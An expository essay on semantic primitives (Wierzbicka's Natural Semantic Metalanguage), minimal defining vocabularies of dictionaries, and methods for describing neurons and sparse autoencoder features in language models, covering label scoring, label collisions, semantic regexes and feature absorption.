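Fodor concluded that nearly every word has its own atom. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka took the opposite view, and in the early 1970s she began looking for a few meanings that could express all the others. With Cliff Goddard and others, she developed the most thorough list of semantic primitives so far, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM). Its primitives, or "primes", are the meanings of ordinary words such as "good", "want", "because" and "die". Goddard (2007) counts about 65 of them in *Semantic primes and conceptual ontology*. Supporters believe these are enough to paraphrase every other word in every language. Lewis would have objected that such a paraphrase, called an explication, is only a translation, but it uses words that readers already understand.

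### How a word gets on the list

A prime has to be indefinable and have an equivalent in every language. Nobody can prove that a word is indefinable. Researchers can only show that all the obvious ways of defining it fail, as Goddard concedes in a passage quoted in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning* (Riemer, 2006). Researchers have found words for the primes in over 90 languages, according to *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025). An equivalent has to match one particular sense of the word. English "move" counts as a prime in "this person can't move" but not in "her words moved me", and NSM researchers use sample sentences like the first to show which sense they mean.

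Ideally, researchers would identify the indefinable words of each language separately and then compare the lists. But Wierzbicka assumed from the start that the lists would match, because she took the primes to be innate. NSM researchers therefore treat universality as a sign that a word is indefinable and indefinability as a sign that it is universal, as Riemer notes, so neither condition is an independent check on the other.

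The rules for combining primes are supposed to be universal too. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists patterns for each prime. WANT, for example, can combine with doing, knowing or saying something. A prime can also have two forms in one language, like "other" and "else" in English.

Explications that use only primes can get very long, so researchers also use what Goddard (2006) calls "semantic molecules", which are intermediate meanings built from primes. For example, an explication of "saddle" might use "horse" as a molecule. Many molecules are specific to one culture, and researchers don't always paraphrase a molecule before they use it. An explication with many unparaphrased molecules is hardly different from a dictionary definition.

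### An explication line by line

"Kill" is hard to paraphrase, even though DIE is a prime. The paraphrase "someone did something to someone else, and because of this, the other person died" is too broad. If a woman insults a man, and he storms out and dies when a bus hits him, the paraphrase fits what she did, but she hasn't killed him. Requiring the death to follow at once would exclude this case, but it would also exclude slow poisoning, which is killing.

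Published explications are more careful. Riemer reproduces Wierzbicka's explication of the Japanese noun "amae", which has no single English equivalent. The glosses she worked from include depending on another person's affection, presuming on their love and behaving like a spoilt child. Her explication has eight lines, about a person X who has the feeling and a person Y who is its object:

1. X has thoughts roughly like the ones in lines 2 to 7. (The Japanese writer Takeo Doi held that amae involves conscious awareness.)
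2. Y is fond of X. In primes, this becomes a good feeling that Y gets from thinking about X.
3. Y would like to help X.
4. Y is able to help X.
5. "when I am near Y nothing bad can happen to me"
6. This relieves X of any need to act.
7. X would like to be close to Y.
8. X feels good as a result.

Lines 2 to 5 are meant to capture the security of someone who takes another's love for granted. The original version of line 6 contains "have to", which is not on the list. HAVE is a prime only in the sense of possession, so a strict version would need to express necessity with other primes, such as CAN and NOT.

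A feverish child who clings to her mother and whines for ice cream is a good example of amae, going by the glosses. But line 5 is false of her, because she knows that bad things can happen to her near her mother: one is happening now. A rich man resting contentedly beside a loyal bodyguard who is fond of him could fit all eight lines, even though he pays for the protection and doesn't presume on anyone's love. A defender could reply that line 1 requires only roughly these thoughts. The lines would then fit the child, but they would also fit more cases like the bodyguard's. Japanese speakers would have to settle both cases.

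Wierzbicka generally answers such objections by saying that explications are open to revision. That is reasonable for any single word, but Riemer points out that the theory becomes untestable if every explication stays provisional. He also thinks the same glosses could have led to a quite different explication of "amae". Ultimately, people can only judge by intuition whether an explication means the same as the word. Riemer accepts that all theories of word meaning have this problem, but he objects to the claim that NSM is more rigorous than the rest.

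### Are the primes universal, and do they explain anything?

Japanese has one ending, *-ba*, for both IF and WHEN. The Australian language Pitjantjatjara has one verb, *kulini*, for both THINK and HEAR. If *kulini* has one broad meaning covering both, then Pitjantjatjara has no word for the supposedly universal THINK. NSM researchers reply that *kulini* has two separate senses, as "crown" does in English. Their grammatical evidence is that *kulini* can introduce a quoted thought with a word for "like this" only when it means "think".

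Riemer answers that English "know" also appears in several grammatical patterns. People know more about something, know that it happened or know what they can do, and NSM treats all of these as one prime. If different patterns prove different senses in Pitjantjatjara, they should do so in English too. Grammar alone therefore can't settle whether *kulini* has more than one meaning. Riemer also cites Jürgen Bohnemeyer, who argues against the requirement that every language have a word or fixed phrase for each prime, and Lisa Matthewson, who doubts that explications use only natural language, without technical devices (the X and Y above look like one).

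Riemer also objects that an explanation works because the listener already knows the words in it, not because they are simple. Suppose a Georgian chemist wants to explain the Georgian word for water to an English speaker, and neither speaks the other's language. She can do it by writing "H2O", which is neither simpler than "water" nor universal, but which the English speaker already knows. Supporters of NSM can reply that everyone already knows the primes because they are innate, but the chemist didn't need them. Riemer concludes that the primes may be useful for representing meanings, but that this wouldn't show that meanings are made of them.

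I think his distinction matters for features.

Readers of feature descriptions already know thousands of English words, so limiting the descriptions to 65 of them helps only if it makes the descriptions easier to compare or translate, or if the features are built from semantic primes.

Riemer also cites Chris Barker's argument that proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", resist paraphrase. This would apply to Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. Goddard has suggested that NSM might work well in some respects and less well in others. Riemer thinks this gives up NSM's main claim, which is that its primitives can express every meaning.

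### The smallest set of words that can define a dictionary

A different way to look for basic words is to take an ordinary dictionary and compute how few words a reader must already know in order to learn the rest from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did this by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. An invented dictionary with eight entries shows how this works:

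- good: not bad
- bad: not good
- big: not small
- small: not big
- person: a human
- human: a person
- giant: a big person
- ogre: a bad giant

No definition uses "ogre", so we can remove it without making any other word harder to learn. After that, no remaining definition uses "giant", so we can remove that too. The other six words form what the researchers call the Kernel. They make up three circles, and a reader who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of its words by looking them up. So the reader must know at least one word from each circle, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that this is enough. Someone who knows "good", "big" and "person" can learn "bad", then "giant", then "ogre".

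To find the smallest such set, let $x_w$ be 1 if word $w$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and solve:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_w x_w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{w \in C} x_w \geq 1 \ \text{ for every circle } C$$

A real dictionary has an enormous number of circles, so the researchers added these constraints only as they needed them. No known method solves all problems of this type quickly. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing gave sets that are only close to the smallest.

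| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Editors at Cambridge and Longman tried to write all the definitions in their learners' dictionaries with about 2,000 common words, but less than a quarter of that number would have been enough.

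A dictionary can have more than one smallest set. The invented dictionary has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because we can choose either word from each of its three circles. Real dictionaries have a vast number of them. So a word being in one of these sets is no evidence that its meaning is more basic than that of a word outside it.

The network also doesn't show whether the definitions are correct. "Not good" is a poor definition of "bad", since many things are neither, and NSM has both GOOD and BAD as primes. If a dictionary defines "paint" as "cover with paint", Fodor's example of the exploding paint factory shows that the definition is wrong, but the network would be the same either way. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also ignored word order, all but the first meaning of each word, and function words such as "if". Several primes are function words, so we can't directly compare their 373 words with NSM's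 65 primes.

The researchers wanted to know which words people have to learn from experience, not what meanings are made of. They think any language can express anything except new sensations. English speakers could learn "Schadenfreude" from a short phrase, but they have to see ochre to know what "ochre" refers to.

In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) tried to deal with multiple meanings by using a program to turn the definitions in eight dictionaries into graphs of concepts. These graphs separate, for example, "admonish" meaning "warn" from "admonish" meaning "scold". As they shrank the graphs, the remaining concepts tended to be more abstract and learned at a younger age. But the conversion lost many definitions, often because different words ended up with the same label, and Goulet and colleagues have not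 yet computed the smallest sets.

### Language models that write explications

Experts can take weeks or months to write one explication. Baartmans and colleagues therefore trained two small language models, which they call DeepNSM, to write them. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write over 440,000 candidate explications, scored these automatically and trained the models on about 43,000 of the best.

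Part of the score, called legality, measures how closely an explication keeps to the primes:

$$10 \times \frac{\text{primes} - \text{molecules}}{\text{total words}}$$

An explication of 20 words with 12 primes, 2 molecules and 6 grammatical words gets 5 out of 10.

The other part, substitutability, measures whether the explication conveys the right meaning. A language model reads a passage with the target word missing, first without the explication and then with it. The score goes up if the explication makes the model assign a higher probability to the right word. It also goes up if deleting the explication's last lines makes the guess worse, which suggests those lines were needed. It goes down if deleting sentences from the passage makes the guess worse, because the explication should have supplied that information. The maximum is 40. The total score is twice the sum of the two parts, or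 zero if the explication contains the target word.

Baartmans and colleagues tested the models on 149 words:

| Source of the paraphrase | Total | Legality | Substitutability | Contains the target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | 13.4 | −4.7 | 12.1 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 1.3% |
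| DeepNSM 8B | 24.6 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 3.3% |

DeepNSM has the best total, and in a blind ranking the researchers put one of its two versions first 46% of the time, against 28% for GPT-4o. But ordinary dictionary definitions made it much easier to guess the missing word. Baartmans and colleagues call this result misleading, partly because about 10% of the definitions contain the word. That can't fully explain the gap, because even if all of those definitions had scored the maximum of 40, the rest would still average about 9, which is more than any of the models. DeepNSM 8B is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the retraining raised the share of primes from 44% to 64% while substitutability fell slightly. Keeping to the primes seems to make explications somewhat less precise, at least when models of this kind write them. All of the models tested are far behind the best models of late 2026,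 and expert explications might also do better.

The primes did better in translation. The researchers used Google Translate to translate each text into one of five languages with little training data, such as Kinyarwanda and Dinka, and back into English. On a standard measure of word overlap with the original, DeepNSM 8B's explications scored 55.6 for Kinyarwanda, compared with 35.1 for dictionary definitions. This is expected if the primes are easy to translate, but a vague paraphrase can score as well on this test as a precise one.

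### Applying the primes to features

The most direct way to apply NSM to a model would be to rewrite feature labels as explications and test them with the identification, firing and effect tests. Some labels would be hard to rewrite. One of the four features in Grindrod's analysis of "growing" responds to words ending in "-ing". WORDS is a prime, but NSM has no primes for letters or sounds, so an explication would have to quote the ending. The label "plural nouns" might become "words that people say when they want to say something about more than one thing", which also fits "crowd" and "both". No one seems to have published such a test on sparse autoencoder features.

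A more ambitious project would be to find a direction for each prime inside the model and check whether other features are combinations of these directions. Adding the directions would not be enough, because "X thinks that Y feels something good" and "Y thinks that X feels something good" contain the same primes and would have the same sum. The model would also need some way to represent who thinks and who feels.

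*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this project. It reports that the primes could be recovered from the internals of four models with between one and nine billion parameters. In one of the models, pushing activations along a direction based on primes changed the emotion about three times as strongly, and twice as selectively, as using the best direction based on appraisals, the judgements about a situation that some psychologists use to explain emotions. That model also treated an explication of an emotion as interchangeable with the emotion itself.

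These results suggest that primes work well for controlling emotion in that model. They are weaker evidence that the model's emotions are made of primes, since a direction can influence an emotion without being one of its parts. Emotions are also a favourable case for NSM, because FEEL, WANT, GOOD and BAD are all on the list. A feature for Python syntax errors or the Golden Gate Bridge would be a much harder test.

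## Short labels and logical formulas for single features

Interpretability researchers have also tried fixed vocabularies, but these contained names of visible things instead of semantic primes. They began with image models, matching single neurons to words and later to logical formulas built from words. For language models, they now usually have another model describe each feature with a short English label.

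### Formulas over named concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put together a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Every concept is an English word for an object, part, scene, material, texture or colour. A neuron in an image model responds more strongly to some places in an image than to others. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as active wherever its response was among its strongest 0.5%, and compared the active area with the area of each concept:

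$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the neuron is active and the concept is present}}{\text{pixels where at least one of these is true}}$$

This score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Each neuron's label was the concept with the highest score, if that score was above 0.04.

English words fit some directions in activation space much better than others. When the researchers replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them, which together hold exactly the same information, the number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. But a neuron can only get a good score if its concept is on the list. For one neuron, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

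Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept this kind of list and allowed formulas that combine its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. An invented neuron that is active on 40 patches of image shows how a longer formula can raise the score:

| Formula | Patches that fit | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 60 | 30 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| water OR river | 80 | 38 | 38/82 = 0.46 |
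| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 45 | 35 | 35/50 = 0.70 |

The denominator is the number of patches that fit, plus the 40 active ones, minus the overlap. "Not blue" excludes three correct patches but also 32 wrong ones.

Mu and Andreas found the last formula for a real neuron, but for that neuron the score rose only from 0.14 to 0.15 and then to 0.16. Across all 512 neurons in the layer, the average score was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. Trying every formula would have taken far too long, so at each length Mu and Andreas kept the ten best and extended only those. This search can miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out.

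A score of 0.099 is low. If the neuron's area and the formula's area are the same size, the overlap is only about 18% of each. The score is low partly because the threshold counts a neuron as active on just 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers 5% of them therefore cannot score above 0.1, even if the neuron is active only where the concept appears.

Despite their low scores, the formulas helped Mu and Andreas find edits that changed models' answers. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water in a picture blue, several models changed their answer to "grotto". They also studied a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons is active when the second sentence contains "nobody", and makes the model more likely to answer "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence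 was about three women preparing a meal. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction", although the two sentences don't contradict each other.

Formulas can also correct a misleading single word. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-concept formula for the same neuron scored 0.17. It includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. A reader would probably sum it up as "sports fields", which is shorter and easier to understand.

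Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 responded to something coherent. For 28 of these, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which were not on the list. The formula names some things with vertical rails but not the rails themselves, so it would wrongly leave out the bars of a prison cell. Someone has to look at the pictures and supply the phrase "vertical rails" as free text.

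### How models write labels, and how researchers score them

Free text became practical on a large scale once language models could write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical recent procedure. The labelling model sees up to ten excerpts in which the feature is most active, along with five from each quarter of its range of activity, and writes one sentence. A second model then gets the sentence and a new excerpt and predicts whether the feature is active. (Some newer methods, such as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), generate the text from the feature's own representation.)

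*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes three common scores, all versions of the firing test. In "simulation", the second model predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. In "detection", it judges whether anything in an excerpt fits the label. "Fuzzing" is the same, except some tokens are marked and the model judges whether those tokens fit.

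In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in one part of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and used simulation to score the labels. Less than 1% of the labels did well, scoring at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf put the number at about 1,000, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 1,700.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these top labels more strictly. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each label, and the labelled neuron was active on them in a sentence in 64% of cases. The researchers also searched a large body of text for things each neuron was active on, and only 50% of those fit its label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

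Such labels could score 0.8 because OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but "2001" is so rare that it probably appears in none of the random excerpts, so the label could still get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, OpenAI's score had almost no relation to accuracy on the stricter test (a correlation of −0.1).

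The labels did even worse on the effect test. If a set of neurons represents years, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer "2001" when researchers replace the neurons' values with those from "The year after 2000 is". Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen ones. Swapping neurons chosen by their measured activity had a much larger effect, so the model did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels didn't help to find them.

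This result is damning for the labels of 2023, but it is weaker evidence about current ones, because today's models write better labels and researchers mostly label SAE features, which are meant to be less mixed than neurons. Scoring is still a problem. Chen examined excerpts on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In 91.3% of the excerpts that activate a feature, its activity peaks on the middle token, because the website cuts the excerpts around the peak. Someone who ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gets 97.9% right, averaged over active and inactive excerpts. Language models that read the labels got 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but this method would still get 88.0% if the marks in inactive excerpts were in random places.

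The language models do not seem to have used this trick, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Labels do contain information. On ordinary excerpts without the cue, one commercial model's predictions correlated with true activity at 0.331 when it was given the right labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. But a high score means little unless we know what a guesser would get without the label.

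Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that excerpts show when a feature is active but not what would change if it were suppressed. They use the model's weights to compute which tokens a feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, on average about a quarter of the features promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The fraction depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, so it doesn't measure how many features have a meaning. Some of the other features may have a role that no topic word describes, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer draws on.

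### Is English too vague?

Huang and colleagues suspected that ordinary language was part of the problem. One of GPT-4's labels, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron is also active on question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Two people could clear up such ambiguities in conversation, but a reader of labels usually cannot ask the model that wrote them.

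Huang and colleagues suggest that something with exact rules, such as a programming language, might be better for labels than a restricted kind of English. Restricted English could make labels clearer, but in their view readers would need training to use it anyway.

A label can be vague or false. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is vague, but a clear label is also possible in English, such as "periods, and no other punctuation". The label "days of the week" is already clear, but it is false of its neuron. Writing labels in a programming language would prevent vagueness, but the labels could be false just as easily.

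### "Gavagai"

Even if a clear label passes every test of when a feature fires, other labels can pass too. Quine described the same problem for human languages in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but as *Concept Alignment* (2024) recounts, "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) and "undetached rabbit part" fit the linguist's observations equally well, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at these. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist to engineers who try to work out what a machine's internal states refer to.

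Suppose that a feature is active on "rabbit" in each of twenty excerpts. Several labels fit, and they differ in what it would take to rule them out:

| Possible label | What could rule it out |
|---|---|
| the word "rabbit" | activity on "bunny" or on French "lapin" |
| small furry pets | no activity on hamsters |
| words that often come before "hole" | strengthening the feature does not make "hole" more likely |
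| undetached rabbit parts | nothing |

More varied excerpts can rule out the first two rivals, and the effect test can rule out the third. These three rivals are the ones that matter in practice. A labelling model given only the twenty excerpts has no evidence against any of them, and it will probably write "rabbits" because a person would.

No test can rule out Quine's own alternative, in the last row, because any text about rabbits is also about their undetached parts. People still manage to learn words. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) argues that they can do so even with infinitely many candidate meanings, as long as they consider some more plausible than others, as when a child tries "rabbit" long before "rabbit stage".

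Labelling relies on the same preference for natural meanings, which is reasonable when features group things the way people do. A feature that groups things in an unfamiliar way will tend to get the most familiar label that fits most of the excerpts, and readers couldn't tell from the label that the grouping is unfamiliar. For example, the neuron for sports fields was labelled "bullring".

### One label on 101 features

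A label can also be true of a feature and fail to single it out. This is common among the 722 features in McCann's study, which have only 235 distinct labels between them. Human experts wrote the labels, so careless labelling by a model cannot be the cause. Of these features, 82.1% share their label with at least one other feature, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. Some of the shared labels are:

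| Label | Features | Places in the models |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

We can measure in bits how much a label helps to find its feature. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of 722 features takes

$$\log_2 722 \approx 9.5 \text{ bits.}$$

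The label "plural nouns" reduces 722 candidates to 101, which is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{722}{101} \approx 2.8 \text{ bits.}$$

The reader still needs the other 6.7 bits to get from 101 candidates to one. This is the worst label in the collection. The average over all features is much better, at 6.65 bits supplied and 2.85 missing. (By coincidence, these are nearly the same two numbers the other way round.)

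If the 101 features were spread evenly over their 18 layers, adding the layer to the label would still leave five or six candidates. The ten features labeled "she" are all in the same layer, so adding the layer would not narrow them down.

Collisions are probably more common in this collection than they would be in a random sample of 722 features, because many of its labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs. McCann notes that the Gemma features in particular are concentrated in one area of meaning. However, a full dictionary can have millions of features, and the number of collisions grows with its size unless the labels become more specific.

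Some collisions are harmless. If two layers both represent that a noun is plural, "plural nouns" is the right label for a feature in each. McCann allows for such cases, which make one of the study's proposed corrections seem too harsh. It divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, so "plural nouns" would keep about 1% of its score however accurate it is.

### Is language or brevity to blame?

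The labels in McCann's study average three words, and 73% have three or fewer. There are far more than enough three-word strings to give each feature its own label, but the experts used only a few of them because they wrote as people normally do, naming a broad category in a short noun phrase.

The people who labeled the features often knew more than they put in the labels. Their optional notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts, several languages, or a tendency to predict "are" and "were". Adding these ordinary English phrases to the labels would have distinguished some of the 101 features. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note with a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

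Mu and Andreas's formulas also became more distinctive as they got longer. When each neuron was labeled with a single concept, only 42% of the labels in use applied to just one neuron, and 15 neurons were labeled "pool table". With up to three concepts per label, 97% of the labels were unique to one neuron, and with up to ten, 100% were.

A bare name is also unique, so the extra words have to help a reader predict which texts activate this feature and not a similar one. McCann proposes a score that tests this. For each feature, researchers would find the features active on the most similar texts. They would then pair a text that activates only the first feature with a text that activates only one of the others, and a judge model would use the label to pick the text that activates the first feature. If the label were equally true of both features, the judge would be right about half the time.

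McCann did not run this test, so we do not know how many of the 101 features a longer label could separate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a related test already in use, with up to 50 excerpts per feature in which that feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider it stronger evidence for a description if it distinguishes a feature from similar ones than if it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

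The difference between two features may sometimes be hard to put into words. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which a different feature is active instead. For example, a feature for plural nouns might be inactive on "mice", "wolves" and forty other plural nouns with nothing else in common. An English description of this feature would have to list the exceptions. The notes and the formulas suggest that most collisions happen because the labels are short, though a few features may need descriptions too long to use as labels.

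### Giving a feature several descriptions

Descriptions can say more about a feature if they don't assume it has a single topic. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes five descriptions for each neuron or feature. It gathers 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activity, sorts them into five groups of similar excerpts, and has a language model describe what each group has in common. OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

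To test a description, the researchers have a model write texts that fit it, then compare the unit's activity on these texts with its activity on others. The score is the probability that a text fitting the description produces more activity than one of the other texts, so a description unrelated to the unit's activity would score about 0.5.

| Units described | Best of five | Average of five | Single label from an earlier method |
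|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The jump from 0.64 to 0.85 compares one label with the best of five, and five attempts have a better chance of scoring well than one. When each GPT-2 XL neuron was given descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, as good as the single real label. The fair baseline for 0.85 is therefore about 0.65, which leaves a real but smaller gain. The average PRISM description is no better than the old label, and a reader who sees all five has to work out which to trust.

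There was no gain for SAE features. This makes sense if an SAE has already separated the topics that a neuron mixes together. But the scores for SAE features are close to what guessing would give with every method, so the test may work badly for features that are rarely active.

Five descriptions of a neuron amount to a free-text formula with its parts joined by OR. They suit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. They would be less helpful for the neuron that responds to vertical rails, because separate descriptions of cradles, buses and fire escapes would hide the rails these objects have in common.

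### A stricter notation

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, took up the idea of a more formal language. Programmers use regular expressions, or "regexes", to describe patterns of characters. A semantic regex can also refer to meanings. It has three primitives:

| Primitive | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| symbol | an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
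| lexeme | any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| field | anything in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |

Modifiers combine these primitives. Two in a row match a sequence, so `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a politician's last name after a title. A vertical bar means "or", a question mark makes a part optional, and a context modifier restricts a pattern to one subject, so "color" in a political context matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". Boggust and colleagues built this set by looking through thousands of features and adding a component whenever a pattern kept coming up.

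GPT-4o-mini described features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B both in this regex notation and in English. The regexes were about as accurate as the English labels. One measure was whether text written from a description activates the feature. On that measure, a statistical test ruled out the regexes being more than 5% worse in any of the three feature dictionaries. On most other measures, the test could not rule this out for all three, although the regexes often scored higher than the weaker of the two kinds of English label. The regexes were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the two kinds of English label.

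The regexes were also more consistent. When the model described the same feature several times from different excerpts, the regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English labels. Matching regexes help people notice when two features do the same thing. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma are both active on "Advertisement", and they have different English labels but the same regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. The shared regex doesn't help anyone tell the two features apart, though, and by McCann's count it is a new collision.

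In one study, 24 AI experts read a description of a feature, either a regex or an English label, and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. They did as well or better with the regex than with the label for nine of the twelve features. For a feature that is active on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the regex included "p.m.", while one person who saw the English label took it to mean any time in the evening. The study is small, and it doesn't measure how often models write good descriptions, because all twelve features already had an accurate regex and an accurate label.

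Regexes can also be too brief. One feature is active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its regex is `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would also activate it strongly. Huang and colleagues worried about this kind of vagueness, and writing the description as a regex does not remove it.

Symbol, lexeme and field are three ways of generalising from an example: to the same string, to other forms of the word, or to other members of a category. Boggust and colleagues call them "primitives", but they are not semantic primitives, because the meaning comes from the English inside the brackets, and there is no fixed list of what may go there. The notation makes the structure of a description explicit but does not analyse its words, so readers must already know what a political title is, just as readers of Katz and Fodor's entry for "bachelor" had to understand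 "who has never married".

Features for exact strings are an exception. If a feature is active only on "54", then `[:symbol 54:]` completely describes when it is active, using characters from a short, fixed list. This works because strings are made of characters. For a feature that stands for painting, the best available formula is something like `[:lexeme paint:]`, which still contains the word "paint" and would also match the word in "a tin of paint".

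## Features that split, combine or form curves

A label describes one feature in one dictionary. If researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, some of its features match the old ones, some are narrower and some are new. So we need to know whether the model has a stable set of features before we ask whether words fit them.

### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes a single broad feature in a small dictionary is split into several narrow features in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting doesn't make features much harder to describe, because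 English has a phrase for the broad feature and each of the narrow ones.

Absorption causes more trouble, because a feature that seems easy to describe is inactive on some words that fit the description. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word. One dictionary has a feature that is active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A feature for forms of the word "short" is active there instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Suppressing the "short" feature made the model much less likely to answer "S". The effect disappeared when the researchers left the feature's "starts with S" component in place and suppressed only the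 rest.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Let $s$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $h$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else about the two words, the activation for "snake" is $s$ and the activation for "short" is $s + h$. Two different dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
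|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $h$ | $s$ | $s$ and $h$ | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $s$ and $s + h$ | $s$ | $s + h$ | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The penalty for an active item is its strength times the length of its direction, so the second dictionary has a lower penalty. But that dictionary works only if its first item stays inactive on "short". An encoder that reads $s - h$ keeps it inactive, because it gives 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in cases like this, where one feature never occurs without another. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

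In this example, the model does represent "starts with S" on the word "short", but the SAE's feature doesn't fire there. The label "words that start with S" therefore describes the model correctly but makes a wrong prediction about the feature. Adding "except 'short'" would correct the prediction but make the label misleading about the model. Some of the arbitrary exceptions that *DECODE* describes may have the same cause. If so, a feature that needs a long list of exceptions is no evidence that the model has a concept without a word. In practice, someone who watches a feature labelled "deception" could miss a kind of deception that a narrower feature has absorbed.

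### The parts of an "Einstein" feature

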